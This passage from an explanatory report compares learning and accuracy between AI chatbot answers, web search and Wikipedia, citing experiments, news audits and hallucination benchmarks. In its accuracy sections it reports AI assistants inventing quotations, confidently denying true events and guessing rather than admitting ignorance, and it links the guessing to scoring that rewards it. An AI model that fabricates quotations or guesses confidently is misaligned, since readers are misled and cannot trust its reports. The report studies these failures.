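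People who used the LLM felt they had learned less than people who used web search. They also put less effort into the advice they wrote, which was shorter, less factual and more generic (Melumad, *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*). The researchers then showed the advice to 1,501 other people without telling them how its writers had learned about the topic. These readers found the LLM users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it (infoDOCKET, *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search*, 2025).

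In an experiment by Melumad and Yun, people who read an LLM's summary gained shallower knowledge than people who read search results, even though both groups saw the same facts. The experiment tested whether LLM users' knowledge is shallower because they see less information, since a search leads to several websites that may disagree or go into odd detail, while an LLM gives one tidy summary. In another experiment, everyone used Google, and people who learned from an AI Overview still had shallower knowledge than those who used the ordinary links.

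Links to the original sources didn't help much either. In an experiment with about 800 people, a version of ChatGPT supplied live web links next to its answers, but only about one in four users clicked on any of them, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*. The ChatGPT users still reported shallower knowledge than people who had used Google. Melumad thinks people lose the motivation to dig further once they have a summary. Pew's finding that people rarely click the links inside AI Overviews fits this explanation.

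Melumad and Yun argue that people learn more from searching because it takes more work. Someone using Google has to choose pages, read them, notice where they differ and combine their information. An LLM does most of that for them. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University who commented on the research for Science News Explores, thinks that LLM users could get some of the same benefit by following the links or checking the facts, but that they don't naturally do so.

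The seven experiments are consistent and the sample is large, but "depth of knowledge" is hard to measure. The researchers relied on what people said they had learned, ratings of their advice, and software that analyzed the text. None of these separates what someone knows from how much effort they put into writing it down. The LLM users said they felt less invested in their advice, so they may have known more than they wrote. That unwritten knowledge wouldn't help a friend who received thin advice, but a student who writes little in an experiment might still do well in an exam.

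The participants also had little reason to try, since they were advising an imaginary friend and their pay did not depend on the quality of the advice. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* reports that later experiments gave the same result on topics that mattered to the participants personally, but that people with a real stake in the outcome might behave differently.

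An earlier experiment had a similar result, using a measure closer to reasoning. In *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), 91 university students used either ChatGPT or Google to research whether sunscreen containing nanoparticles is safe, then recommended what to do. The ChatGPT users found the task less demanding but justified their recommendations less well. They used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than current ones.

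### More trials of chatbots against search

Several more recent trials have measured learning with tests and written arguments, and most of them found smaller differences or none.

The speed comparison in *Search or Chat?* was a by-product of one of these trials. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen had participants list arguments on both sides of a familiar debate and explain their own view, both before and after researching it. Chatbot users came up with an average of 2.77 new arguments and search users 2.58. Chatbot users averaged 2.82 for reasoning on a scale from 0 to 4, and search users averaged 2.85. Neither difference is statistically significant.

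This is only moderately good evidence that the two tools teach equally well. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a gap of about half a standard deviation, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. By a rough calculation from their figures, the true difference could range from 0.4 fewer new arguments with the chatbot to 0.8 more. The researchers also suggest that people may already know most of the arguments in old debates, which leaves either tool little to teach. With both tools, people who started with strong opinions reasoned less well afterward.

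Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, reached a similar result on politics with a larger sample. In randomized trials with 2,858 people, published in 2025, they compared chatbot conversations with people's own internet searches. Both made people more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by about the same amount, across several models and political issues. But judging whether a statement is true is easier than explaining a policy, and the trials provide little evidence of how deeply people understood the issues.

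*Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) reports a longer trial, in which 80 people at home spent eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google. Each morning they received a subtopic, such as how to eat well while traveling, and spent at least ten minutes on it. Later they wrote a diary entry about how they had looked for information. The Google users added "-ai" to every search to remove the AI Overview. At the end everyone took a test that included reading a nutrition label, comparing meal plans and writing a three-day plan.

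ChatGPT users scored 11.62 on average and Google users 12.86, a gap of about 0.55 SD. The reported *p*-value of 0.069 is above the usual limit of 0.05 and appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same figures gives about 0.14, so chance could explain the gap quite easily.

Attrition is a bigger problem. Of the 40 people in each group, only 14 ChatGPT users and 21 Google users finished. The rest dropped out, or the researchers removed them for poor diary entries. Random assignment makes two groups comparable only at the start, so the ChatGPT users who finished may differ from the Google users who did.

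Two questions did show a significant gap, and both asked people to use what they had learned. Before the eight days, 64% of ChatGPT users and 62% of Google users interpreted a nutrition label correctly. Afterward, 57% of ChatGPT users and 95% of Google users did. On a question comparing animal and plant protein, 21% of ChatGPT users and 57% of Google users were right. The researchers analyzed each multiple-choice question separately, which makes a chance finding more likely, but the diaries suggest a reason for both gaps. Several ChatGPT users wrote that they had wanted to see real labels, and one complained that the chatbot "automatically assumes that everyone eats meat."

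The diaries are the most useful part of this study, because they record how people went about learning:

| Behavior | Share of ChatGPT diary entries | Share of Google diary entries |
|---|---|---|
| Started with a narrow or personal question | 33% | 4% |
| Browsed without a specific need | 9% | 44% |
| Chose information by the credibility of its source | 0% | 31% |
| Checked a claim against another source | 3% | 19% |
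| Came away with a product such as a meal plan or grocery list | 47% | 6% |

A ChatGPT user would give their height and weight and ask how much protein to eat, while a Google user would look up how much protein people need. The ChatGPT user gets a more useful answer that day, but the Google user learns a principle that still applies when their weight changes. Mittal and colleagues do not claim that these habits caused the lower scores.

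People can like a study tool without learning much from it. In *Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience*, Taneja, Singh and Goel (2026) had 124 people who had majored in biology study meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Each person used one of three tools built on the same textbook: a chatbot that answered in text and pictures, a chatbot that answered only in text, or a search tool that highlighted relevant passages and figures. All three groups studied for about 18 minutes and then answered ten questions.

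The chatbot with pictures produced the highest average score (7.24), followed by the search tool (6.77) and the text-only chatbot (6.55). Only the gap between the two chatbots is statistically significant. Participants still rated the text-only chatbot as easier to use and more engaging than the search tool, and just as good as the chatbot with pictures.

Seven of the ten questions involved a picture, which put the text-only group at a disadvantage. Its members could open the textbook's diagrams in another tab, but several complained about having to switch back and forth. The result is therefore mostly about diagrams, and it counts against any AI answer that describes in words what a reader needs to see. People who used the search tool also edited their notes about 50% more often than the text-only group. The researchers suggest that note-taking may explain why the search users learned about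 as much with a tool they liked less.

### A gain that lasted a week

The strongest evidence that a chatbot can help people learn comes from an experiment at Middlebury College, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). In it, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Everyone received an introductory text and had Wikipedia open in a browser tab. One group could use any AI tool and also had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, open in a tab. The other group could not use AI and had Google open instead.

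Students then took a five-question test without any help. About a week later they returned, took a ten-question test on the same subject and wrote another essay, again without help. The researchers had not told them there would be more tests, and very few had looked anything up in between.

On the first test, which had five questions, the students who could use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. On a ten-question test a week later, they scored 5.1 points higher. The gains were about a third of a question on the first test and half a question on the second. Both equal 0.27 standard deviations (SD), because scores varied less on the longer test. Both results are statistically significant, but not by much. The confidence interval for the first runs from just above zero to about 0.5 SD.

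Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could account for up to a third of the immediate gain. Proctors saw more students break the rules during the test in the AI group, and more students in that group admitted it afterward. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but the AI group spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. The AI group also enjoyed the task more.

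Only about two thirds of the students who could use AI did so. An LLM classified each student's ChatGPT conversations. In 49% of cases, the student mainly used the chatbot for help with their own work, for instance by having it explain a concept. In 32%, the chatbot mainly did the work for them, usually by drafting the essay. The rest were mixed or off-topic.

| | Students who had AI explain things | Students who had AI do the work |
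|---|---|---|
| Essay quality with AI available | +0.05 SD | +0.54 SD |
| Essay quality a week later, without AI | +0.22 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Test score on the day | +0.44 SD | +0.33 SD |
| Test score a week later | +0.29 SD | +0.19 SD |

All of these figures are differences from the students who had no AI. Students who had ChatGPT draft for them turned in much better essays that day but no better ones a week later, so the extra quality had come from ChatGPT. The test results are less clear, because both kinds of users were ahead of the students without AI a week later but neither gain is statistically significant on its own. The students also chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place.

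The gains were small for students with the lowest grades or entrance-exam scores (about 0.05 SD) and larger for most of the others. Karell and colleagues found similar gains at every level of education, but their readers all received the same finished text. Getting a good explanation from a chatbot takes some skill, and the students who most needed help may have been less skilled at this.

### Why the results conflict

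Read together, the trials look contradictory:

| Study | People | Comparison | What people had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karell and colleagues, second trial | About 1,900 | AI summary or shortened Wikipedia text | Answer factual questions at once | Ahead by 0.48 SD |
| Melumad and Yun | 10,462 | LLM or web search | Write advice for a friend | Behind |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2,858 | Chatbot or internet search | Judge political statements | Level |
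| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | 194 | Chatbot or search engine | List arguments and justify a view | Level |
| Mittal and colleagues | 35 who finished | ChatGPT or Google for eight days | Answer questions and plan meals | Behind, not significantly |
| Taneja and colleagues | 124 | Text-only chat or textbook search | Answer questions, mostly with pictures | Behind, not significantly |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | AI allowed or not | Answer questions at once and a week later | Ahead by 0.27 SD both times |

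Much of the conflict between these findings arises because the studies measured different activities. Karell and colleagues measured reading. They chose the topic, supplied the text and kept the two versions equally long, so the results could depend only on how well the text conveyed its facts. A model that writes short, plain sentences has an advantage there. Melumad and Yun measured the whole process of finding out about something, in which Google users had to choose and combine sources and LLM users did not. A summary can be better to read and still leave its reader with less to say than an hour of searching through sources would.

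Differences in study time explain the results better than whether people did their own searching, since search users mostly didn't learn more than chatbot users in the other trials. Contractor and Reyes's two groups studied for equally long, and so did those of Taneja and colleagues. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's chatbot users spent longer than their search users. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, people decided when to stop, and infoDOCKET reports that LLM users spent less time on their results. A chatbot may teach as much per minute as a search engine, or more, and still teach less overall because people stop sooner. Contractor and Reyes make this point about the gain they found, saying that many students use AI to save time in ordinary college work, and whether they learn more depends on what they do with it.

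Results also depend on the kind of test. A multiple-choice question about how many workers went on strike only requires the reader to recognize the right answer among four or five options. Writing advice requires remembering what matters, putting it in order and caring enough to write it down. In Alison Hills's terms, the multiple-choice answer shows that someone has taken in a fact, while the written advice comes closer to giving an explanation in their own words. AI users did best on factual questions and worst on free writing. However, when the Middlebury students wrote an unaided essay a week later, those who had been allowed AI wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question. Their essays were also better overall, though not significantly. So free writing does not always put AI users at a disadvantage, at least when they have had the same study time as others and a chance at prizes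 for doing well.

How much people learn from AI may also depend on whether they ask for an explanation or accept an answer. Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 other estimates from 13 randomized trials of AI and learning. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 SD, but the estimates varied widely. High-school students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary version of GPT-4 solved more of the practice problems but then scored 0.19 SD lower on an exam they took without it. In other trials, where a teacher guided the sessions or the system worked as a tutor, students gained between 0.21 and 0.34 SD. Most of these trials took place in classrooms and taught skills such as algebra or coding, so they apply only loosely to someone reading about a strike. They are still relevant because people learned less when the AI did the part of the work that was supposed to teach them.

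When someone looks something up, an AI answer usually sorts and connects the causes for them. People can do some of that work themselves by asking follow-up questions, but the diary study by Mittal and colleagues suggests that many use such questions for other purposes, such as getting a meal plan. Those questions don't help them learn the subject they looked up.

### What holds up, and the missing experiment

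The evidence does not support a general rule that people learn less from AI answers. The Middlebury result conflicts with that rule, and two other trials found no difference. The evidence that people learn more from AI than from Wikipedia comes from Karell and colleagues' second trial and applies only to short texts, main facts and immediate recall. Within those limits the evidence is good, because the sample was large and the design was fair in most respects.

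Melumad and Yun's narrower finding also stands. People who get a ready-made summary and have no particular reason to read further tend to stop there, and then give thinner advice. Adding links doesn't change this, because most people don't open them. Newer models are unlikely to change it either, since better summaries give people even less reason to look further. The older trials are a less reliable guide to how well chatbots explain things, because most used GPT-4o or something weaker, and current models write better answers and include pictures more often.

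Satisfaction is a poor guide to learning. The clearest evidence is the text-only biology chatbot and the drop in people's confidence when they have to explain how a zipper works. Readers who find an AI answer clear and pleasant are judging its style, which doesn't show how much they learned.

None of these trials compared a full Wikipedia article with a current chatbot, which is the choice readers face. Contractor and Reyes came closest, since all their students had Wikipedia open, but they do not separate the students who read it from those who didn't. An experiment that settled the question would need to combine several features that have so far appeared only in separate trials.

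People would start with a question they want answered, such as why a strike ended. They would be randomly assigned either the full article as it appears on Wikipedia or a chatbot they could question freely. Half of each group would study for a fixed time, say 15 minutes, and the other half would stop when they liked. If chatbot users learned less only when they could stop early, the cause would be how little time they spent. If they also learned less in equal time, the cause would be something about the answers themselves.

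People would take the test without warning, once the same day and again a month later. Historians who had seen neither the article nor any AI answer would write the questions, so that the test could cover facts found only in the article. People would have to give dates and names, explain the ending in their own words, and predict how a strike with money from the national unions would have gone.

The trial would also have to be large. If the true difference is about 0.2 SD, close to the average in Contractor and Reyes's collection, a trial needs roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Two tools and two time rules make four groups, or 1,600 people. If a quarter of them didn't return after a month, the researchers would have to recruit about 2,100, only slightly more than Karell and colleagues had in their second trial. Showing that a fixed time removes the gap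 would take about twice as many people, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own margin of error.

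## How often is each wrong, and can readers tell?

It is hard to say whether Wikipedia or AI answers are wrong more often, because researchers have tested them on different subjects and counted errors in different ways. The best-known test to use the same procedure on Wikipedia and a competitor dates from 2005 and compared Wikipedia with the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

### Wikipedia against Britannica

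In late November 2005 John Seigenthaler, a retired American newspaper editor, complained in USA Today about his Wikipedia biography. For about four months it had falsely linked him to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy, a claim an anonymous visitor had added as a joke. Two weeks later the journal Nature published a comparison that made Wikipedia look much better.

Nature's reporters chose science subjects that both Wikipedia and Britannica covered and sent each pair of articles to a specialist, without saying which was which. They got back 42 usable reviews. The specialists found eight serious errors, such as misunderstandings of important concepts, four in each encyclopedia. They also found 162 smaller errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or roughly four per Wikipedia article and three per Britannica article.

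Britannica published a long rebuttal, "Fatally Flawed", in March 2006. It complained that some of the text Nature sent to reviewers came from Britannica's yearbook or its encyclopedia for students. Some reviewers, it said, received only excerpts and then reported facts as missing that appeared elsewhere in the same article. It also objected that Nature had not checked the reviewers' criticisms, many of which Britannica considered mistaken. Finally, it pointed out that Nature had counted about a third more errors in Wikipedia, yet had told its readers that Wikipedia came close to Britannica.

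Nature refused to withdraw the article. Its editors replied that the reviewers had not known which text was which, so their mistakes should have affected both encyclopedias equally. That is a good answer to the complaint about reviewers' mistakes, but not to the one about excerpts, because Britannica was objecting to how Nature had cut Britannica's articles. The comparison also covered only science, probably Wikipedia's strongest subject at the time. Wikipedia's volunteers had corrected the errors the reviewers listed by late January 2006.

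Later audits mostly covered a single field. In 2014 a German team led by Jona Kräenbring compared Wikipedia's information on 100 drugs with pharmacology textbooks. The information agreed with the textbooks 99.7% of the time, but the articles contained only about 84% of what the textbooks did. In 2011 the political scientist Adam Brown had found that articles on American elections and officeholders were also nearly always accurate but often left things out.

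Robert Hasty and other American doctors reached a much harsher verdict, also in 2014. They reported that Wikipedia's articles on nine of the ten costliest medical conditions in the United States conflicted with the medical literature. This conflicts less with Kräenbring's result than it seems to, because Hasty's team judged whole articles, while Kräenbring's counted individual pieces of information. A long article could therefore fail Hasty's test despite being mostly right. Medical papers also contradict one another, so in some of the conflicts the paper may have been wrong.

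In 2025 a Stanford team led by Sina Semnani used LLMs to search the English Wikipedia for statements that contradict each other, and estimated that at least 3.3% of its facts conflict with another fact in the encyclopedia. At least one statement in each conflicting pair must be wrong, but the method cannot find a mistake that no other statement contradicts, so 3.3% is not an error rate.

### AI answers to questions about the news

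The most extensive audit of AI answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated the work, and the BBC led it. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot (Microsoft's chatbot), Gemini and Perplexity (an AI search service), and collected answers in 14 languages. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether they separated opinion from fact.

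The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, according to the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). That figure includes answers that were correct but had a missing or unsuitable link. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had significant errors of fact or quotation and 14% lacked context that a non-expert would need. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than the other assistants, mostly because of its sourcing. All four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy errors, between 18% and 22%.

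Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. Pope Francis died on April 21, 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him in May. When the broadcasters asked in late May who the pope was, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named Francis in answer to at least one of them. Copilot made this error even though its answer gave the date of Francis's death and linked to the Dutch Wikipedia's article about him, which was up to date.

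Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant problems in 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 soccer World Cup, and in 48% of those about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Answers were worst on questions about fast-moving stories, detailed figures or disputed opinions. Most of what people look up in an encyclopedia is more like the World Cup question.

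The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, because AI assistants compete with them for audiences and their own journalists judged how the assistants had used their work. Each question began with a request to use that broadcaster's sources where possible, which probably made sourcing problems more common than they would be for an ordinary user. These objections apply less to the finding that one answer in five contained a significant inaccuracy, although journalists may be stricter than most readers about what counts as significant.

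Newer models have done better on news, though on a different test. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports an accuracy of 93.7% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the third-best score, and 85.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5, the fifth-best. The researchers told every model to cite its sources. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 84.7% of cases, the lowest rate, and GPT-5 in 97.8%, the second-highest. Readers therefore cannot judge an answer by whether it has links.

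An answer can also be poor even when its facts are correct, so factual errors alone don't measure how good an answer is. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got the facts right but failed on context and judgment, thereby lending some legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

### How often models guess

A widely quoted figure for AI errors is the "hallucination rate" published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. It comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of difficult factual questions on subjects such as business, health, law and software. Graders class each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the firm then calculates

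*hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)*

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often, among the questions the model failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. It does not measure how many of the model's answers are wrong.

These two quantities were far apart for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. At its highest effort setting, it had the best accuracy on the test, 79%, and the best net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It therefore answered about 12% of these hard questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate, the share of incorrect answers among the 21% of questions it failed to get right, was about 57%, so when it did not know the answer it guessed more often than not.

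The opposite case is LFM3-1.7B, which had one of the lowest hallucination rates on the list, at 8%. With only about 1.7 billion parameters, it cannot store many facts, so its low rate must come from declining to answer most of the questions rather than from answering them correctly.

In October and November 2026 the firm reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. Google's models had much lower rates, at 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates measure guessing, so the 59% does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of its facts wrong. The gap between the companies still matters to readers, because an answer of "I don't know" at least sends them to look elsewhere.

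When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) blamed guessing on how developers usually score models. Suppose a model has a one-in-four chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a test gives a point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a guess earns 0.25 points on average and admitting ignorance earns zero, so the model scores best by always guessing. If the test also takes away a point for each wrong answer, the same guess loses half a point on average, and guessing raises the score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. OpenAI's researchers have made the same argument about training.

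At that launch, in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a false answer to a difficult question than a correct one. Fable 5.2's score of 67 a year later is a large improvement, especially since the firm had removed the questions that had become too easy. The questions are still harder than most of what people ask, and models must answer them from training alone, without searching the web. A chatbot that searches before it answers will often do better.

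### An encyclopedia that a model wrote from memory

Tests with short questions reveal little about the long, article-like replies that many people read. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) tested such replies in *LLMpedia* by having models write whole encyclopedias without access to sources. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the largest one, and two open-weight models, from DeepSeek and Meta, wrote smaller ones.

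GPT-5 mini began with an article on Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American military research during the Second World War. It proposed six or seven headings, wrote the text under them, and linked names that might deserve their own articles. The software removed duplicates and links that were too general, such as "engineer", and put the rest in a queue. The model then wrote those articles, which contained new links, and so on. It produced 1,008,947 articles this way, from more than 70 million links, for roughly $3,500.

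Saeed and Razniewski checked samples of the articles in three steps:

1. A second model, GPT-4.1 nano, extracted up to ten separate factual claims from an article.
2. The software fetched evidence using only the name of the subject, so that the article's own wording could not influence what it found. The evidence was either the Wikipedia article on that subject or pages from 133 selected websites.
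3. GPT-4.1 nano labeled each claim as supported by the evidence, contradicted by it, or impossible to verify from it.

In a random sample of 1,000 of GPT-5 mini's articles, 567 were on subjects that Wikipedia also covered. The evidence supported 68.4% of the claims in those 567 articles and contradicted 1.2%. The remaining 30.5% could not be verified.

Wikipedia supported a smaller share of the claims as distance from Vannevar Bush increased. It supported 94% of the claims in articles one link away from him. Six links away, where the subjects were more obscure and Wikipedia covered only half of them, it supported 56% and left 43% unverified. It contradicted 2% or less at every distance. Of the 433 sampled subjects that Wikipedia did not cover, 311 had usable evidence on the selected websites, and that evidence supported 57.6% of the claims.

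The main question about this study is how to interpret the unverifiable claims. Saeed and Razniewski argue in the main paper that the model did not invent more on more obscure subjects, and that the evidence did not cover the facts it had learned. There is some support for this. Of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a scholarly society, Wikipedia supported four and did not have enough information to settle the other six, but the selected websites confirmed five of those six.

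However, the checker can label a claim as contradicted only if the evidence addresses the point. If a model invents a minor award for an obscure chemist, Wikipedia's article on her will hardly ever state that she didn't win it. Such inventions are counted as unverifiable, so the false share on subjects that Wikipedia covers could be anywhere from 1.2% to about 32%. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) are more cautious in *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper about the project's website. They write that the evidence cannot distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible hallucination, and they warn that some of the subjects may not exist.

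One person tested the checker on a fairly small sample, comparing 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each kind, with Wikipedia. The person agreed with it on about nine in ten of the supported and unverifiable claims. The checker was less reliable on contradictions. It counted 33 contradicted claims among the 99, while the person counted 24.

On well-known subjects the model did much better. When Saeed and Razniewski had it write about the subjects of Wikipedia's 1,000 most-edited articles, Wikipedia supported 86% of the claims and contradicted 0.8%, a better result than Grokipedia's articles on the same subjects got. Letting the model reason for longer before writing made it slightly less accurate in every setting, because it added speculative detail. GPT-5 mini is a small model, and a current large one would probably know more, but it would still write about some subjects where readers could not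 check its claims.

This test cannot compare Wikipedia's accuracy with a model's, because it uses Wikipedia as the answer key. It does show that a model becomes less reliable on less familiar subjects while writing just as fluently. Wikipedia's article on an obscure subject is usually short or missing, so readers can at least tell that little is known about the subject or that nobody has written it up.

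### Different errors and different repairs

Wikipedia's most typical faults are vandalism, outdated passages, and gaps. Much vandalism is obvious, such as an insult in the middle of a biography, and readers will ignore it. A gap misleads only readers who assume the article is complete. Outdated passages are more dangerous because they look like the rest of the text, though the revision history shows when someone last changed them.

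AI answers also go out of date, as the answers about the pope show, but their distinctive faults are made-up claims that read fluently and citations that do not support the text. When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham, England, had gone on strike, the answer included a list of key quotations. One, attributed to a city council spokesperson, was not in the cited BBC article or anywhere else the BBC could find. Another reworded what a union leader had said. In the EBU audit, 12% of the 1,053 answers containing direct quotations had significant problems with those quotations.

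A confident tone makes such errors harder to question. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it answered that they had not been and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. In fact, two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station on a mission planned for eight days. The assistants declined to answer only 0.5% of the broadcasters' questions, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC test.

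Wikipedia can repair crude damage quickly. Researchers at the University of Minnesota estimated in 2007 that editors undid 42% of damaging edits almost immediately, before the changes were likely to mislead anyone. Since 2010 a program called ClueBot NG has automatically reverted the most obvious vandalism, usually within seconds. But a plausible falsehood can last much longer. An article about an invented Australian Aboriginal god, Jar'Edo Wens, stayed in the English Wikipedia for almost ten years before editors deleted it in 2015. Wikipedia's longest-lasting errors are therefore much like AI hallucinations, well-formed statements that nobody has a reason to doubt.

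A company cannot correct a single sentence inside a language model, but when it improves the model or the search behind it, millions of answers change at once. The BBC tested the same four assistants in December 2024 and again about six months later, and the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The drop is too large to be chance, and it happened even though the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second.

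Significant inaccuracies appeared in 31% of the 362 AI answers in the first round and 25% of the 237 in the second, a small drop that chance could explain. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. An AI company's fixes reach far more readers than a Wikipedia editor's, but nobody outside the company can choose which errors it fixes or see afterward whether it fixed them.

### Can readers spot a false statement?

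Errors do less harm if readers notice them. Discernment is how much more credible a reader finds true statements than false ones. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) tested whether discernment depends on how text is presented. They ran two preregistered experiments with 1,222 people in total.

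In the first study, 556 people in the United Kingdom saw answers to six general questions, such as how many people died when the Titanic sank. Three answers were accurate and three contained two to four errors each. Half of the participants saw the errors in one set of three answers, and half saw them in the other set. Some errors were false facts, and others were contradictions that people could spot without knowing the subject, such as advice to make loud noises on meeting a wolf so that it would not notice you.

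Everyone got answers with the same wording, but one group saw them on a page that looked like Wikipedia, a second watched a recording of ChatGPT typing them, and a third watched a video of Amazon's Alexa speaking them. After each answer, people rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable it was. The second experiment, with 666 people, used four questions and added versions without any brand name.

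People told accurate from inaccurate answers best when they read the static page. They did worst with the voice in the first experiment, and about equally well with the voice and the chatbot in the second. The gap between voice and page was statistically significant in both experiments, but the gap between chatbot and page was significant only in the second (*p* = 0.029, against 0.212 in the first). The evidence that a spoken answer weakens judgment is therefore firm, but the evidence that a typed chat does so is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Brand names made no difference, so readers were not simply trusting Wikipedia's reputation or distrusting ChatGPT's.

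Anderl and colleagues think there are two causes. Readers can go back over a written sentence, but listeners usually hear it once. People also expect a partner in conversation to be truthful, so they give some of that trust to text that arrives as a reply. In other research the team cites, people found Wikipedia, ChatGPT and plain text equally credible after researchers made ChatGPT's conversational side less noticeable. Anderl and colleagues' own participants said the voice and the chatbot felt more like an intelligent being than the page did. But the team measured that feeling without varying it, so it may not be the cause.

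The participants watched someone else's exchange about subjects they had not chosen. In a real conversation the effect could be stronger, because people would feel more involved, or weaker, because they could ask the chatbot about anything that looked odd.

A Polish study published in November 2026, *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero), found a clearer difference between a chat and an article. Its 405 participants rated the credibility of four short health texts from 1 to 5. Two agreed with a fact-checking service's verdicts, for instance that vitamin C supplements do not prevent infections. Of the two false texts, one promoted drinking urine as a treatment and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Each person saw all four texts in the same format, as an online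 article, a ChatGPT conversation or discussion forum posts.

| Presentation | True claims | False claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT reply | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format had no significant effect on the true claims, but the false ones scored about 0.4 points higher as a ChatGPT reply, a little under half a standard deviation, and higher still as a forum post. The conversational format may therefore explain the increase, as Anderl and colleagues suspected, rather than any special trust in machines. Frequent chatbot users were no better or worse at resisting the false claims.

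These numbers have several limitations. The study used only four texts, and one of the "true" ones, which said that soaking the feet in warm water helps to lower a fever, rests on limited evidence. The formats differed in more than conversation, since the article had a photograph and the forum posts carried a user name that suggested medical expertise. About 80% of the participants were women, and most were students. The study also used an online article rather than an encyclopedia page, although both are static text. Even in the ChatGPT version, participants on average rated the false claims below the middle of the scale, so they were more doubtful than convinced.

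How much people say they trust AI in general predicts little of this. According to BBC research cited by the EBU, just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries. According to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*, 6% of people in the United Kingdom say they trust answers from AI chatbots. The questions differ, which may account for much of the gap. Anderl and colleagues' participants rated online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy source overall, but found the same statements more credible when a voice or a chatbot supplied them.

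### How often readers open the sources

Readers who cannot tell whether a statement is true by reading it can still check its source. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, tracked the eye movements of 96 students at a Chinese vocational college while they researched two tasks. A third had only an AI system, a third had only web search, and a third had both. All of them had instructions to verify what they found.

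The students with only AI finished fastest and trusted their results most, but they looked at source material least and made fewer attempts to compare sources. Those with both tools spent the largest share of their time on evidence (27.9%) and scored highest on a follow-up task, for which they kept the same tools. The experiment's design partly explains these differences, since students without a search engine had fewer places to check. The results also show only what students do when told to verify information, and most people looking something up have no such instruction.

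Records of ordinary use suggest that few readers of either channel open the sources:

| Channel | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Page views with a click on a reference | 0.29% |
| Google AI Overviews | Visits with a click on a link inside the overview | 1% |
| ChatGPT, October 2024 to July 2025 | Sessions that led to a visit to another site | 5.4% |
| ChatGPT, July 2025 | Messages that led to a visit to another site | 1.3% |

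The Wikipedia figure, about one page view in 300, comes from a month of records that Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues analyzed in 2020. Readers clicked on references about four times as often on computers as on phones, and more often in short or poor articles than in good ones, which suggests that many were looking for what the article lacked. Chapekis and colleagues reported the AI Overviews figure from American browsing data. The ChatGPT figures come from *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), which also draws on American browsing records.

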